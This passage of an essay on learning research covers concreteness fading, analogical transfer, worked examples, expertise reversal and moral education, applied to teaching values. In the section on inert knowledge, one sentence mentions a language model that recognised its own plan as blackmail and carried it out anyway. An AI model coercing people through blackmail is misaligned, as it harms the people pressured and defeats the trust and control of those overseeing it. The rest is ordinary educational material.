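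Trninic and colleagues then questioned Kaminski's use of the cups. In Kaminski's version, a full cup represented 0, so combining two full cups gave a full cup. This fits the familiar sum ⅓ + ⅔ = 1, but in this structure 1 + 2 makes 0, so the familiar sum misleads the student. They used an empty cup as 0 instead. They also presented every task as a children's game because the original cover stories for the concrete versions were rather odd, such as one about a pizzeria whose cook burned part of every order.

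With these changes, 38 Swiss students who learned with cups scored 95% on their own material, against 70% for 38 who learned with shapes. On the ladybird test, the cups group scored 73% against 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cups group did slightly better on a test with tennis balls. On a test with ordinary numbers and a five-hour clock instead of a three-hour one, they scored 78% against 70%, which was not statistically significant in the full sample. Trninic and colleagues changed the cups and the stories together, so their results don't show which change mattered more, although the researchers suspect the cups.

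The dispute therefore gives little support to the idea that abstract teaching transfers better in general. A concrete example has extra features, and whether they help depends on whether they match the rule and also appear in the next case.

### Starting with the concrete and removing it

*Concreteness fading* combines some of the benefits of concrete examples and abstract symbols. The teacher begins with a familiar case and removes detail in steps until only the symbols remain. A lesson on the number three might go from three apples to a picture of three apples, then to three red dots, three tally marks and finally the numeral 3. The psychologist Jerome Bruner recommended this order in the 1960s. He thought learners who had seen only the symbols would have no images to fall back on if they forgot how the symbols worked.

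In *"Concreteness fading" promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*, McNeil and Fyfe (2012) taught 73 undergraduates using Kaminski's materials. One group learned with arbitrary symbols and another with cups, pizza and tennis balls. A third group, the fading group, started with the cups, then learned that the Roman numerals I, II and III would stand for the levels of liquid, and finally that any symbols could be used. All three groups answered 24 practice questions and took a 24-question transfer test on the same day, a week later and three weeks later.

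On the same day, the symbols group averaged 21.0 and the concrete group 16.7, a clear advantage for abstract symbols, much as Kaminski would have predicted. But the concrete group improved to 19.1 after a week and 19.8 after three weeks, while the symbols group stayed at about 21, and by then the difference was no longer statistically significant. McNeil and Fyfe suggest that memories lose some of their surface detail over time, particularly during sleep, and that the students may have learned something from taking the tests.

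The fading group did best, even though it had started with the misleading full cup. It averaged 22.9 over the three tests, compared with 20.0 for the other two groups combined. After three weeks, 14 of its 20 remaining members had a perfect score, compared with 17 of 45 in the other groups.

The students attended a highly selective university, and many scored close to the maximum, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. The fading group also saw a wider variety of material than the concrete group, whose cups, pizza and balls all involved remainders, so variety may explain part of the result. McNeil and Fyfe cite one earlier experiment that did vary the order, in which Goldstone and Son (2005) taught a scientific principle through animations of ants looking for food. Students transferred the principle better when the animations changed from realistic ants to plain dots than when the dots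 came first. Fyfe, McNeil and Borjas (2015) found a pattern in children similar to the one in undergraduates. According to Learning & the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning*, children who saw only abstract material struggled with the early practice problems and children who saw only concrete material had the lowest transfer scores, while the fading group did well on both.

The garage owner could teach a value in the same sequence, beginning with the customer's cracked mirror, retelling it as "a business broke something and the customer had not noticed", and finishing with "tell people what they need to know and cannot check for themselves". But choosing which details to remove is harder here than in mathematics, where the shape of a cup has nothing to do with addition. The garage caused the damage, and it is much less obvious whether that fact belongs in the rule.

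## How comparing cases helps learners find the principle

Learners can find out which details belong in a rule by looking at a second case that lacks some of them. For example, a call about tyres would show the apprentice that the owner's honesty isn't limited to damage. Comparing cases also makes people more likely to think of a lesson when they need it. Experiments on problem solving suggest that learning from examples most often fails because the lesson doesn't come to mind.

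### The general and the doctor

A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and cannot operate. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Karl Duncker, the psychologist who made the problem famous, reported that only 2 of 42 people gave this answer, both after prompting.

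Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story with the same structure as the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. He divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress together. Only 8% of students solved the tumour problem without a story. Among students who read the general's story, could look back at it and knew it might contain a hint, 76% solved the problem at least in part.

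In a later experiment, 27 students memorised three stories for what they thought was a test of recall, with the general's story in the middle. They then tried the tumour problem. The experimenters told 12 students that one of the stories might help, and 11 of these solved the problem. Only 3 of the other 15 did, and two of those three gave a partial answer and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Poor memory doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had recalled about three-quarters of the general's story. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* repeated the comparison and also found that a hint helped.

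Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, put the typical solution rates at about 10% with no story, 30% after a story and 75% after a hint. Since about 10% would have solved the problem anyway, only about a fifth of the students seem to have noticed the connection between the story and the problem on their own.

A vivid example can also make people less likely to look for other answers. Among students who had read nothing, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had read the story about the general.

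### Why a remembered case goes unused

The students who needed a hint had inert knowledge of the story, meaning they knew it but did not apply it unprompted. They failed at an earlier step than the language model that called its own plan blackmail and went ahead anyway, because they did not notice on their own that the two situations were alike.

Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature a person notices in a situation activates memories that share it. When several features activate the same memory, their effects add up, and the memory comes to mind once the total passes a threshold. Some features are *structural*, meaning they affect whether a solution will work. For example, the fortress is in the middle of the country, so troops can reach it from many sides. Other features are on the *surface* and make no difference to the solution, such as whether the target is a fortress or a tumour.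 A problem about a doctor shares few surface features with a story about a general, so it is more likely to remind people of hospitals than of the general.

In one of Holyoak and Koh's experiments, students had learned the tumour problem and its solution in a psychology course. Three to seven days later, they received a problem about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could repair the filament but would break the glass around it, and a weak one would do nothing. Although no one mentioned the course, 17 of the 21 students thought of aiming several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 1 of 10 students whose textbooks did not describe the tumour problem.

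Holyoak and Koh think the most likely reason for this success is that lasers resemble X-rays much more than soldiers do. But the students had also discussed the tumour problem in class and seen an illustrated explanation, so they may have learned it better than people who read a story once.

If values work the same way, the apprentice will probably remember the call about the mirror when she scratches a car door, but she is less likely to remember it years later when she miscounts the club's subscriptions. To make the later memory more likely, the owner needs her to remember the lesson in a form that has less to do with cars.

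### What a second story adds

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, gave some students two stories with the same solution. In the second, a fire chief saves a house by having the neighbours surround a burning woodshed and throw their buckets of water all at once. The students summarised both stories and described their similarities. Both before and after a hint, they solved the tumour problem more often than students who had read one of these stories and an unrelated one. Those who described more of the shared solution also did better.

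A second story might have helped even without the comparison. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) tested this with 77 students. All of them read and summarised two stories, but only half had to describe how the stories were similar.

| Stories | Task | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the solution | compare | 47% | 68% |
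| Two with the solution | no comparison | 16% | 74% |
| One with the solution, one unrelated | compare | 16% | 53% |
| One with the solution, one unrelated | no comparison | 25% | 30% |

Students who read two matching stories without comparing them were no more likely to think of the solution unprompted than students who read only one. After a hint, though, they did as well as students who had compared the stories. Comparison apparently helped students notice that the stories were relevant but made little difference to whether they could apply them. Each group had only 19 or 20 students, so the percentages are rough.

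Stating the principle also helped. In one of the 1983 experiments, 143 students read and compared the stories about the general and the fire chief. For half of them, each story ended with its hero explaining that several small forces from different directions may have the same effect as one large force. Before any hint, 62% of the students given this principle solved the tumour problem, compared with 40% of those who read the stories alone. After a hint, the totals rose to 82% and 67%. *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of this result, from a collection of student projects published in 2023.

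Gick and Holyoak found that adding a similar statement of the principle to a single story helped little. A principle and a pair of cases therefore seem to support each other. Learners can compare the cases to see which parts of each story the principle refers to, and use the principle to judge which similarities matter.

### Comparing two broken promises

Two short cases show how analogical encoding, or learning by comparison, works.

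Dana has promised to drive her neighbour to a hospital appointment on Thursday. On Tuesday a friend invites her to Thursday's races, and she accepts. She puts off telling the neighbour until Thursday morning. By then he can't find another lift, so he misses the appointment.

Marcus has promised a colleague some sales figures for a grant application due on Friday. On Tuesday he falls ill and realises that he won't finish them. He says nothing until Friday morning. By then nobody else has time to prepare the figures, and his colleague misses the deadline.

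The learner first *aligns* the cases by working out which people and things correspond. Dana corresponds to Marcus, the neighbour to the colleague, and the lift to the figures. In Gick and Holyoak's account, people start from a relation that looks similar in both cases, then expect the things they have matched to keep playing parallel roles. Here the learner might start with the two promises, match the people who made them, and then look for what each did next.

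The learner then keeps the relations that both cases share. In both, someone made a promise, and another person relied on it and made no other arrangements. The first person found out days ahead that the promise would fail but kept quiet, which left the other person no time to find help. The learner discards the hospital, the races, the illness and the grant because each appears in only one case.

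Comparing the cases leaves the learner with a schema they can put into words: "If you are going to break a promise, tell the person while they can still make other plans." The learner may remember this schema alongside the cases or instead of them.

Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) argue in *Reviving Inert Knowledge* that the schema is easier to recall in new situations than either case because it has fewer details that fail to match. Suppose the learner has promised to bring a projector to a village film night and breaks it the day before. Her memory of Dana might consist of the five shared relations and four details, such as the car and the hospital. The new situation matches five of these nine features, or 56%. Her memory of another film night, when the caterer forgot the popcorn, might match six of nine, or 67%, and so come to mind first. The schema contains only the five relations,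 so it matches completely. Real memories aren't lists of features, but the example shows why removing detail can help.

Comparison also makes people notice relations they would otherwise overlook. Gentner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who described cigarettes mentioned things like paper and tobacco, while those who compared cigarettes with time bombs wrote that both do their damage after a period in which nothing seems wrong.

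But the method keeps everything the cases share, including features the teacher didn't intend. If Marcus had gone fishing instead of falling ill, the learner might have learned "don't put your own fun before a promise", which wouldn't help someone who has just broken a projector. Both cases also end with a serious loss, so a learner could reasonably conclude that keeping quiet is fine as long as the other person won't lose much. A teacher who disagrees needs a third case in which the promise was about something trivial, such as returning a paperback.

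### Consultants who compared two deals

Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson tested comparison on a practical skill, negotiation, in a series of experiments. They taught people to use a *contingent contract*, an agreement whose terms depend on how a future event turns out. For example, the seller of a used car may be sure that the engine will last another year, while the buyer doubts it. They can agree on a low price now and a further £300 if the engine is still running in twelve months. Each expects to do well out of the deal, so they don't have to agree about the engine. New negotiators rarely think of this kind of agreement, and often miss chances to use it even after someone has explained it to them.

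Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner had found in 1999 that comparing cases helped people transfer the idea to a new negotiation. The 2009 paper reports a larger test with 124 management consultants, with about 15 years of work experience on average, who had come to a negotiation training programme and were keen to learn. All of them read the same two examples of contingent contracts. One group read both and then described the parallels between them, while the other described the solution in each example separately.

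Next, the consultants tried to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience. Finally, they negotiated in pairs over a new case in which a contingent contract would leave the two parties better off overall. The new case had a different setting from the examples.

| Outcome | Compared the cases | Studied them separately |
|---|---|---|
| Described the whole principle | 44 of 64 people | 24 of 60 people |
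| Recalled an example that fitted it fully | 35 of 64 people | 21 of 60 people |
| Used it in the negotiation | 59% of pairs | 33% of pairs |

The two examples were on consecutive pages, yet only 17% of the consultants in the second group mentioned any link between them. So experienced professionals who wanted to learn, and who spent about 45 minutes on the material, mostly did not compare cases unless asked to.

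The consultants' improvement in recalling past deals, shown in the middle row of the table, fits the view that comparison produces a schema, which people can then use to search their memories. Another explanation is that comparison changes how people see later situations, so that once they have learned to look for a disagreement about the future, they notice such disagreements more often. That could explain why the consultants did better in the negotiation, but it fits the recall result less well, because it couldn't change how they had stored a deal from years before.

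Two more experiments gave the same result. In one, 14 of 19 people who compared cases recalled an example that fully fitted the principle, against 5 of 17 who studied the cases separately. In the other, 18 of 36 people who compared cases did so, against 10 of 64 who either studied the cases separately or read only one.

A teacher of values could use this. After comparing Dana with Marcus, a learner may remember a time when someone let her down in the same way, and see for the first time what was wrong with it. She can then use that memory as another case to compare.

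The negotiation is a limited guide to teaching values. It took place right after the lesson, and the contract benefited the people who used it, so using it required no sacrifice.

### A week later

The benefit of comparing two stories can disappear quickly. In another experiment by Catrambone and Holyoak, 97 students read two stories like the one about the general. About half compared them, while the others summarised them a second time so that both groups did a similar amount of work. All the students then spent half an hour on a questionnaire for a different study. Some tried the tumour problem right after the questionnaire, and the rest tried it a week later in a different room.

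| Delay and task | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, compared | 11% | 71% |
| 30 minutes, did not compare | 10% | 58% |
| One week, compared | 7% | 47% |
| One week, did not compare | 6% | 38% |

Before the hint, none of the groups did noticeably better than people who had never read a story. Half an hour and an unrelated questionnaire were enough to stop students from using what they had learned unprompted. Many could still use the stories after a hint, including 78% of those whose descriptions had captured some of the shared solution and 48% of the others. This suggests they had learned something from the comparison.

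Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got students to use the solution without a hint after a week and in a new setting. They gave them three stories instead of two and asked detailed questions that directed attention to the important parts of each story. They also reworded the tumour problem slightly to bring out a feature it shared with the stories. A teacher can easily supply a third case and better questions, but nobody rewords the situations in which people later have to be honest. A temptation to deceive may well come in words that hide the resemblance, such as "Let's not worry him yet" instead of "keep quiet until it's too late".

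There is also little evidence from ordinary schooling on whether effects last or carry over to very different situations. Dlugosch's *Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer* (2023) combined 797 measured effects of lessons meant to help school students transfer their knowledge. The lessons influenced transfer, but she concluded that current research concentrates on near transfer.

### Cases before the rule, or after it

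Even if learners benefit from both cases and a stated principle, the teacher has to decide which comes first. Advocates of *productive failure* want students to struggle with a problem before hearing the explanation, because they think the struggle helps students understand what the explanation is for. Advocates of direct instruction object that beginners spend much of their effort on wrong approaches and may never reach the right one. They would explain first and let students practise afterwards.

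Two of the experiments from 1980 bear on this dispute, although Gick and Holyoak did not design them to settle it. In one, 45 students had to work out for themselves how the general could capture the fortress. Of the 22 who thought of sending small groups down different roads, nine went on to solve the tumour problem, as did three of the other 23. The overall rate of 27% was far below the 76% in the earlier experiment, where students had simply read the general's solution. Both sets of students knew that the first problem might help with the second.

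This supports the objection that many learners won't discover the solution on their own. But no one explained the general's solution to the learners afterwards, and advocates of productive failure consider that explanation essential.

The other experiment came a little closer to testing the effect of struggling first. Twenty students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes, read the general's story, and then tried the problem again. On the first attempt, 10% solved it, and on the second, 35% solved it without a hint. Of 17 students who read the story before seeing the problem, 41% solved it without a hint. Struggling first did not noticeably help students see how the story could help. However, the experimenters presented the story as a separate memory task, while a teacher would have told the class that it contained the answer.

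The 1983 experiment with the stated principle supports adding a principle to a pair of cases, but it doesn't settle which should come first either. The principle came at the end of each story, before students compared the two, and no group read it before the stories.

A practical reason to let learners compare cases before they hear the rule is that the teacher can then find out what they have inferred. If a learner reads about Dana and Marcus and says "never make promises you might break", the teacher can ask whether Marcus should have foreseen his illness. A learner who has just heard the approved rule will probably repeat it even if she had a different one in mind, and the teacher may never find out.

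## Worked examples and why experts need them less

Those who want teachers to explain first and let students practise afterwards rely heavily on the work of John Sweller, an Australian educational psychologist. Sweller (2016), in *Story of a Research Program*, traces his views to a number puzzle that he and two students gave to undergraduates. The task was to turn one number into another using only two moves, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 29. For example, the undergraduates could get from 15 to 19 by way of 45, 16 and 48. Every solution alternated the two moves, and the problems differed only in how many times the moves had to be repeated. The undergraduates solved nearly all the problems, but very few discovered the alternation rule.

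Sweller thinks they used a common strategy called *means-ends analysis*. The solver compares the present position with the goal, chooses a move that reduces the difference, and repeats this until she reaches the goal. She multiplies when the number is too small, as at 15, and subtracts when it is too large, as at 45. She can reach 19 without looking back at her earlier moves, so nothing prompts her to notice the pattern. If Sweller had told her the rule, which takes one sentence, she could have solved a puzzle of any length.

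### Why searching for an answer interferes with learning

Sweller's explanation grew into *cognitive load theory*, which starts from the limits of *working memory*. Working memory holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about and can handle only a little new information at a time. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and much of it consists of schemas. However much a schema contains, it takes up about as much room in working memory as a single item, so people who know a subject can think about far more of it at once.

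*Cognitive load* is the demand a task makes on working memory. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, distinguishes between the load that comes from the ideas themselves and *extraneous* load, which comes from how a teacher presents them and doesn't help students learn. Searching for a solution creates extraneous load because the student has to keep in mind the goal, the current position, the difference between them and the possible moves. *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) argues that this leaves too little capacity for acquiring schemas.

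If searching for a way to reach a specific goal interferes with learning, students should learn more when they don't have one. Sweller and Marvin Levine found that people transferred what they had learned from puzzles much better when the puzzles had no specific goal. A geometry teacher can get a similar effect by replacing "find angle X" with "find as many angles as you can", because students then have no specific goal to work backwards from.

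A more direct remedy is to show students the solution. The *worked example effect* is the finding that students who study worked examples do better on a later test than students who solve the same problems themselves. According to The Learning Scientists' *Worked Examples*, in the typical experiment one group alternates between studying examples and solving problems, while the other only solves problems.

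### Algebra by example

Sweller and Cooper tested this with algebra in 1985. A worked example of the kind they studied might ask the student to solve (a + b)/c = d for a, then show two lines:

a + b = cd

a = cd − b

Students took much less time to study examples than to solve problems, and they later solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, in about half the time and with a fifth of the errors according to Matuschak's notes on *The Use of Worked Examples*. The benefit was limited to problems with the same structure as the examples. A student who had seen the solution above would do well on (x + p)/q = r but might do no better than anyone else on a/c + b = d, although the same rules of algebra solve both. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners know the general rules only through a few schemas, and that they may need a lot of practice on a wider range of problems before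 they extract the rules themselves.

Later research has confirmed the main effect. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies of students from primary school to university. On average, students who studied worked examples scored about half a standard deviation higher than comparison students (g = 0.48). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied worked examples did better than about 68% of the comparison students. The examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

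Some worked examples don't help. When Sweller's team moved from algebra to geometry and physics, they found no benefit, and it took them several years to work out why. A typical geometry example puts a diagram in one place and statements such as "angle ABC = angle XYZ" in another, so students have to search for each angle before they can understand the statement. This search uses up the mental capacity that the example was supposed to free. Once the researchers wrote the statements on the diagram, the examples helped.

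### Steps with and without reasons

Even a clearly laid out example may leave out why each step is there. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from Examples*, reprint one about a box that contains 3 red balls and 2 white ones. Someone draws two balls without putting the first one back, and the student has to find the probability of drawing red and then white. The solution counts 5 balls, 3 of them red, for the first draw, and 4 balls, 2 of them white, for the second:

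3/5 × 2/4 = 6/20 = 3/10

A student could copy this procedure by always subtracting one from the second denominator. She would then get the wrong answer in a problem where the first ball goes back in the box, because the second fraction should be 2/5 and the result 6/25. If the second step included a short explanation, such as "4 balls, because the first is still out of the box", she would know when to subtract.

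Textbooks often leave such reasons out. Chi, Bassok and colleagues, in *Self-Explanations*, describe a physics example in which a block hangs from three strings tied together in a knot. The second line tells the student to treat the knot as "the body" but doesn't explain why she should choose the knot and not the block. (The forces from all three strings meet at the knot, and since it isn't moving, they must cancel out.)

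Chi and colleagues studied how students cope with these gaps. Eight people who had never taken a college physics course spent 8 to 29 hours working through chapters of a textbook. Before they reached the examples on Newton's laws of motion, they had to answer questions about the laws correctly. They then studied three worked examples, saying what they understood after each line, and solved 19 problems. Twelve of the problems closely resembled the examples. The other seven came from the end of the chapter and were harder to match to any example. The researchers then compared the four students who did best with the other four.

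| Average per student | Four best solvers | Other four |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of Newton's laws stated beforehand, out of 12 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Physics explanations per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Explanations based on Newton's laws, per example | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Score on problems like the examples | 96% | 62% |
| Score on end-of-chapter problems | 68% | 30% |

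Better and weaker problem solvers could state the principles equally well before they saw an example. The better solvers then used the principles to explain the steps in the example. One student, on reading that the body remained at rest, commented that the forces had to cancel out, since otherwise it wouldn't be at rest. The weaker solvers more often described the diagram in words or made a remark that was only partly relevant.

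This result is useful for choosing between principles and examples because all eight students had received both, and the better solvers were the ones who connected them. However, eight students is a very small sample, and Chi and colleagues grouped them by their results, so the better solvers may simply have been more able people who also happened to explain more.

Experiments that train students to explain examples give stronger evidence. Atkinson and colleagues describe one by Alexander Renkl and his co-workers on calculating interest. Half the students had about 15 minutes of training, in which they heard why self-explanation matters, watched someone do it and practised with a coach. The others practised thinking aloud. The trained students explained far more, by about two standard deviations, and did better on transfer problems.

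### Asking for explanations

Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples with prompts to self-explain, such as "why is this step correct?", had smaller benefits than examples without them.

The two findings may be compatible, because a prompt does not guarantee a good explanation. Renkl found that most students explained examples passively or superficially when left to themselves. Those who did well either predicted the next step before looking at it or related the steps to the principles behind them. A student who doesn't know how to do either may answer a prompt by rewording the step. Renkl also told some students they would have to teach the material to someone else, expecting this to make them explain it to themselves more thoroughly. Instead, it made them more anxious and seemed to hamper their learning.

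Whether self-explanation helps also depends on the material. In another study that Atkinson and colleagues report, training in self-explanation helped students with algebra word problems but not with rearranging equations. If an example shows only a routine procedure, there may be little to explain, so prompting students to explain it wastes their time and attention. Most lessons about values give pupils plenty to explain, though a pupil can still answer "because it's honest" every time without thinking.

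Teachers can also build some of the explanation into the example. Richard Catrambone, who ran the experiments with the general and the fire chief described earlier, found that students solved new problems better when an example grouped its steps by what they achieved. Labeling each group helped, and the wording of the label mattered surprisingly little. He thinks the grouping makes students ask themselves why those steps belong together.

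Adding a second worked example can help learners more than adding a general description of the procedure. In an experiment by Reed and Bolstad, college students learned to solve problems about people who work at different speeds. Those who saw a simple example and a complex one did better on the test than those who saw a single example and a written list of the steps. However, the list gave no reasons for the steps, and might have helped more if it had.

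### Examples of mistakes

Teachers can also show learners something done badly. Suppose the garage owner keeps the apprentice's draft, "brakes all done", and shows it, crossed out, to the next apprentice as a warning. The newcomer may think the draft was too curt unless the owner explains that one part had not arrived and the customer would have driven off believing his brakes were finished.

*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared flawed examples with correct ones or with problem solving. On average, the flawed examples helped only slightly (g = 0.136). They helped more when the lesson explained the error or prompted students to explain it. Barbieri and colleagues found the opposite for prompts in worked examples generally. This is likely because students can benefit from a correct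 example even if they only copy it, but copying a flawed example does harm, so they have to understand the flawed example to gain anything from it.

Barbieri and colleagues also found that correct examples alone helped more than incorrect examples, whether the incorrect ones appeared alone or with correct ones. A teacher with time for only a few cases should therefore probably start with examples of good conduct and save examples of bad conduct for learners who know enough to see what went wrong.

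### When guidance becomes a burden

Worked examples help beginners by leaving them less to work out themselves. People who can already work it out may do better without the examples, which is the idea behind expertise reversal.

According to Kalyuga, a learner needs guidance on what to do next in a task, either from her own schemas or from the teacher. A novice with neither has to search, which takes up working memory. An expert who is given an explanation she doesn't need also uses working memory, because she has to read it, compare it with what she already knows and reconcile any differences. She may find it hard to ignore the explanation when it is in front of her.

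Kalyuga and Sweller tested this in 2004 with high school students learning to calculate distances in coordinate geometry. They used a quick test of prior knowledge to split the students into a lower and an upper half of 21 each, then had them either study worked examples or solve problems. The first row of this table shows the result, and the other two rows show comparisons from Kalyuga's review. Figures are in standard deviations, and positive ones mean that learners did better with more guidance.

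| More guidance compared with less | Less knowledgeable | More knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples or solving geometry problems | +1.20 | −0.36 |
| Wiring diagrams with or without explanatory text | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Definitions above difficult words or in a glossary at the end | +1.08 | −0.79 |

The wiring study is especially persuasive because it followed the same trainees over time, so differences in ability between groups cannot explain the change it found. At first, the trainees learned much more from diagrams with explanations written into them. After intensive training, they did better on a fault-finding test with the diagrams alone, and rated those diagrams easier to process.

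In some studies, the advantage of guidance shrinks or disappears as learners gain knowledge but doesn't reverse. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covered 60 studies with 176 results and almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, and those with a lot did better with less, by 0.428. So giving experts too much support hurts their learning nearly as much as giving beginners too little.

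The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of young children. "Low" and "high" knowledge are also relative. The upper half of a school class counts as knowledgeable in one study and might count as novices in another, so a teacher can't use the averages to decide when to withdraw support.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Cognitive load theory attributes it to the work of processing redundant information. Learning and the Brain adds a motivational explanation, that experts may feel close guidance takes away their autonomy. Other researchers found that knowledgeable readers understood a science text better when it explained less, and suggested that the gaps made those readers think harder. These explanations have different implications for teaching values. An experienced nurse required to take a basic course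 on honesty with patients probably won't run out of working memory, but she may well resent the course and stop listening.

Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas (2012), in *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*, found a similar pattern in sport. Novice players performed well when they concentrated on technique and accuracy, but this hampered experts, who did better when conditions favoured speed.

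In the wiring study, written explanations became a burden as learners gained expertise, just as worked examples do, and the more knowledgeable geometry students did better with practice on problems. These findings therefore don't show that experts need principles where beginners need examples. Atkinson and colleagues cite a model by Anderson, Fincham and Douglass that fits this. In the model, a learner first solves problems by comparing them with known examples, then develops verbal rules, and after long practice no longer has to consult the rules. Eventually she has seen enough cases that she can often recall a solution directly. The model describes skills such as programming, but values may develop in a similar way. An experienced doctor, for example, may know at once that a patient needs to hear the truth and think of the reason only afterwards.

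### Removing the help a step at a time

As students become more expert, a course has to move from worked examples to independent work. *Guidance fading* does this gradually. With the red and white balls, the student would first study the full solution. In the next problem, the teacher would leave out the final multiplication, and in the one after that, the second draw as well. Eventually the student would receive only the question. Removing the last steps first is called backward fading.

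Fading also gives learners a reason to think about the missing steps. In a study by Robin Stark, students who filled in blanks in worked examples, and then heard whether they were right, explained the examples better and did better at transfer than students who saw complete solutions.

How quickly students should move from worked examples to solving problems alone depends on how much they already know. Kalyuga's review includes a 2005 study by Reisslein that compared slow and fast transitions. Less knowledgeable students did better with the slow transition, by 1.30 standard deviations, and more knowledgeable students did better with the fast one, by 0.47. In a mixed class, a fixed timetable will therefore be too quick for some students and too slow for others. A teacher can avoid this by removing each step of an example only when the student has shown that she can supply it herself.

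### From right answers to dilemmas

Most of this research consists of short experiments on mathematics, science and technical skills, where problems have agreed answers. Many of the tests measure near transfer, and some use the same equation with different letters. The benefit can also fade. In *Effects of Worked Example on Students' Learning Outcomes in Complex Algebraic Problems* (2023), 72 students aged 14 and 15 improved after learning from worked examples but had lost part of the improvement by a later test.

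Sweller also limits cognitive load theory to knowledge that schools exist to pass on, such as algebra. He excludes knowledge that people evolved to acquire without teaching, such as how to speak a first language or interact with others. Values could belong to either kind. Children learn a good deal about fairness from playing together, but people don't learn the rules on conflicts of interest that way.

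The theory also predicts no benefit from worked examples when the material is simple. Learners run out of working memory only when they have to consider several connected things at once. The apprentice doesn't need a worked example to understand "never mislead customers about their cars". She might need one for a case in which several considerations conflict. Suppose a customer who has come in for tyres asks whether his brakes are all right, and she suspects that a colleague left something loose last month. The owner could work through it with her as follows:

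1. Check the brakes before answering, because a guess could frighten the customer or reassure him wrongly.
2. Tell him what you found, because he cannot inspect them himself and his safety depends on them.
3. Leave out the colleague's name, because the customer can decide what to do without it.

If the owner gave her only the three instructions, she might learn to protect colleagues in every case. She can infer from the reason in the third step that she should name the colleague if the customer does need to know, for example because that colleague is about to work on the customer's other car.

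But another experienced mechanic might think that the customer has a right to know who worked on his brakes, and no calculation would show that he was wrong, whereas a calculation can settle the example about the red and white balls. A researcher who wanted to test the lesson would first have to decide which answers to mark as correct.

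## Teaching moral values to people

Learners often know the right thing to do but don't do it, even when everyone agrees on what it is. This rarely happens in algebra, where a pupil who knows the answer has no reason to write a different one. With values, it starts at an early age. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I should but I won't*, found that children aged three to eight said that they and other children should share equally, and predicted that others had shared equally with them. But when they had the chance to share, they didn't do so equally, although the gap between what they said and what they did narrowed with age.

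These children didn't need anyone to explain the rule. Teachers of values also have to get learners to care about a value enough to give something up for it, and they can learn little about how to do that from the research on puzzles and equations.

### One habit or many

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when the children thought nobody could check. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) reported that a child's honesty in one situation was a poor predictor of the same child's honesty in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was less a single trait than a collection of habits, each tied to particular situations.

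Later psychologists objected that a single test is a poor measure of character, just as one sum is a poor measure of someone's arithmetic. If any two tests of honesty correlate at r, then a child's average over k tests correlates with the same child's average over k other tests at

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose r is only 0.2. With ten tests in each set, R is 2/2.8, or about 0.71. So children may differ quite reliably in how honest they are over a year, even though this hardly helps predict what a particular child will do on a given day.

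Both readings should make people cautious about experiments on moral education, most of which measure conduct once, in one setting, soon after the lesson. A child who admits to peeking at a toy may have become more honest in general, or may have learned only to admit to peeking at toys.

### What adults do and what they say

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tested whether children follow an adult's example or advice, often by making the two conflict. In an experiment that James Bryan and Nancy Walbek published in 1970, children watched an adult play a game for prizes and then either give some of the winnings to charity or keep them all. The adult also spoke in favour of giving, in favour of keeping, or about something else. When the children played the game and could donate their own winnings, the adult's actions influenced how much they gave, but the adult's words made little difference.

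J. Philippe Rushton used a similar design in 1975 and tested the children again about two months later. The adult's example still affected what they gave. The adult's words had little effect at first but seemed to matter more by then. *The moral, or the story?* (Rottman, Zizik and colleagues, 2020) cites this experiment as a case in which moral learning increased after a delay. A test on the day of the lesson may therefore underestimate the effect of preaching.

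Words had a stronger effect in *Preaching and Practicing* (Rosenhan, Frederick and Burrowes, 1967), which studied self-restraint. An adult taught children either a strict or a lenient standard for when they could reward themselves, and also followed either a strict or a lenient standard. Children kept to the strict standard best when the adult both taught and followed it. Teaching and example both had powerful effects, but teaching had clearly the stronger one. Children who saw an adult be strict with them but lenient with himself broke both strict and lenient rules more than the other children did.

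One possible reason for the difference is that children already know what giving to charity is, but have to learn the standard for self-reward. An adult who recommends giving tells them nothing new, while an adult who gives away prizes shows them that people do it even when it means giving something up. An example is less informative about a standard for self-reward, because a child who watches someone take a prize after a good score can't tell how good the score had to be. Similarly, learners who watched someone collect coloured shapes often missed part of the rule.

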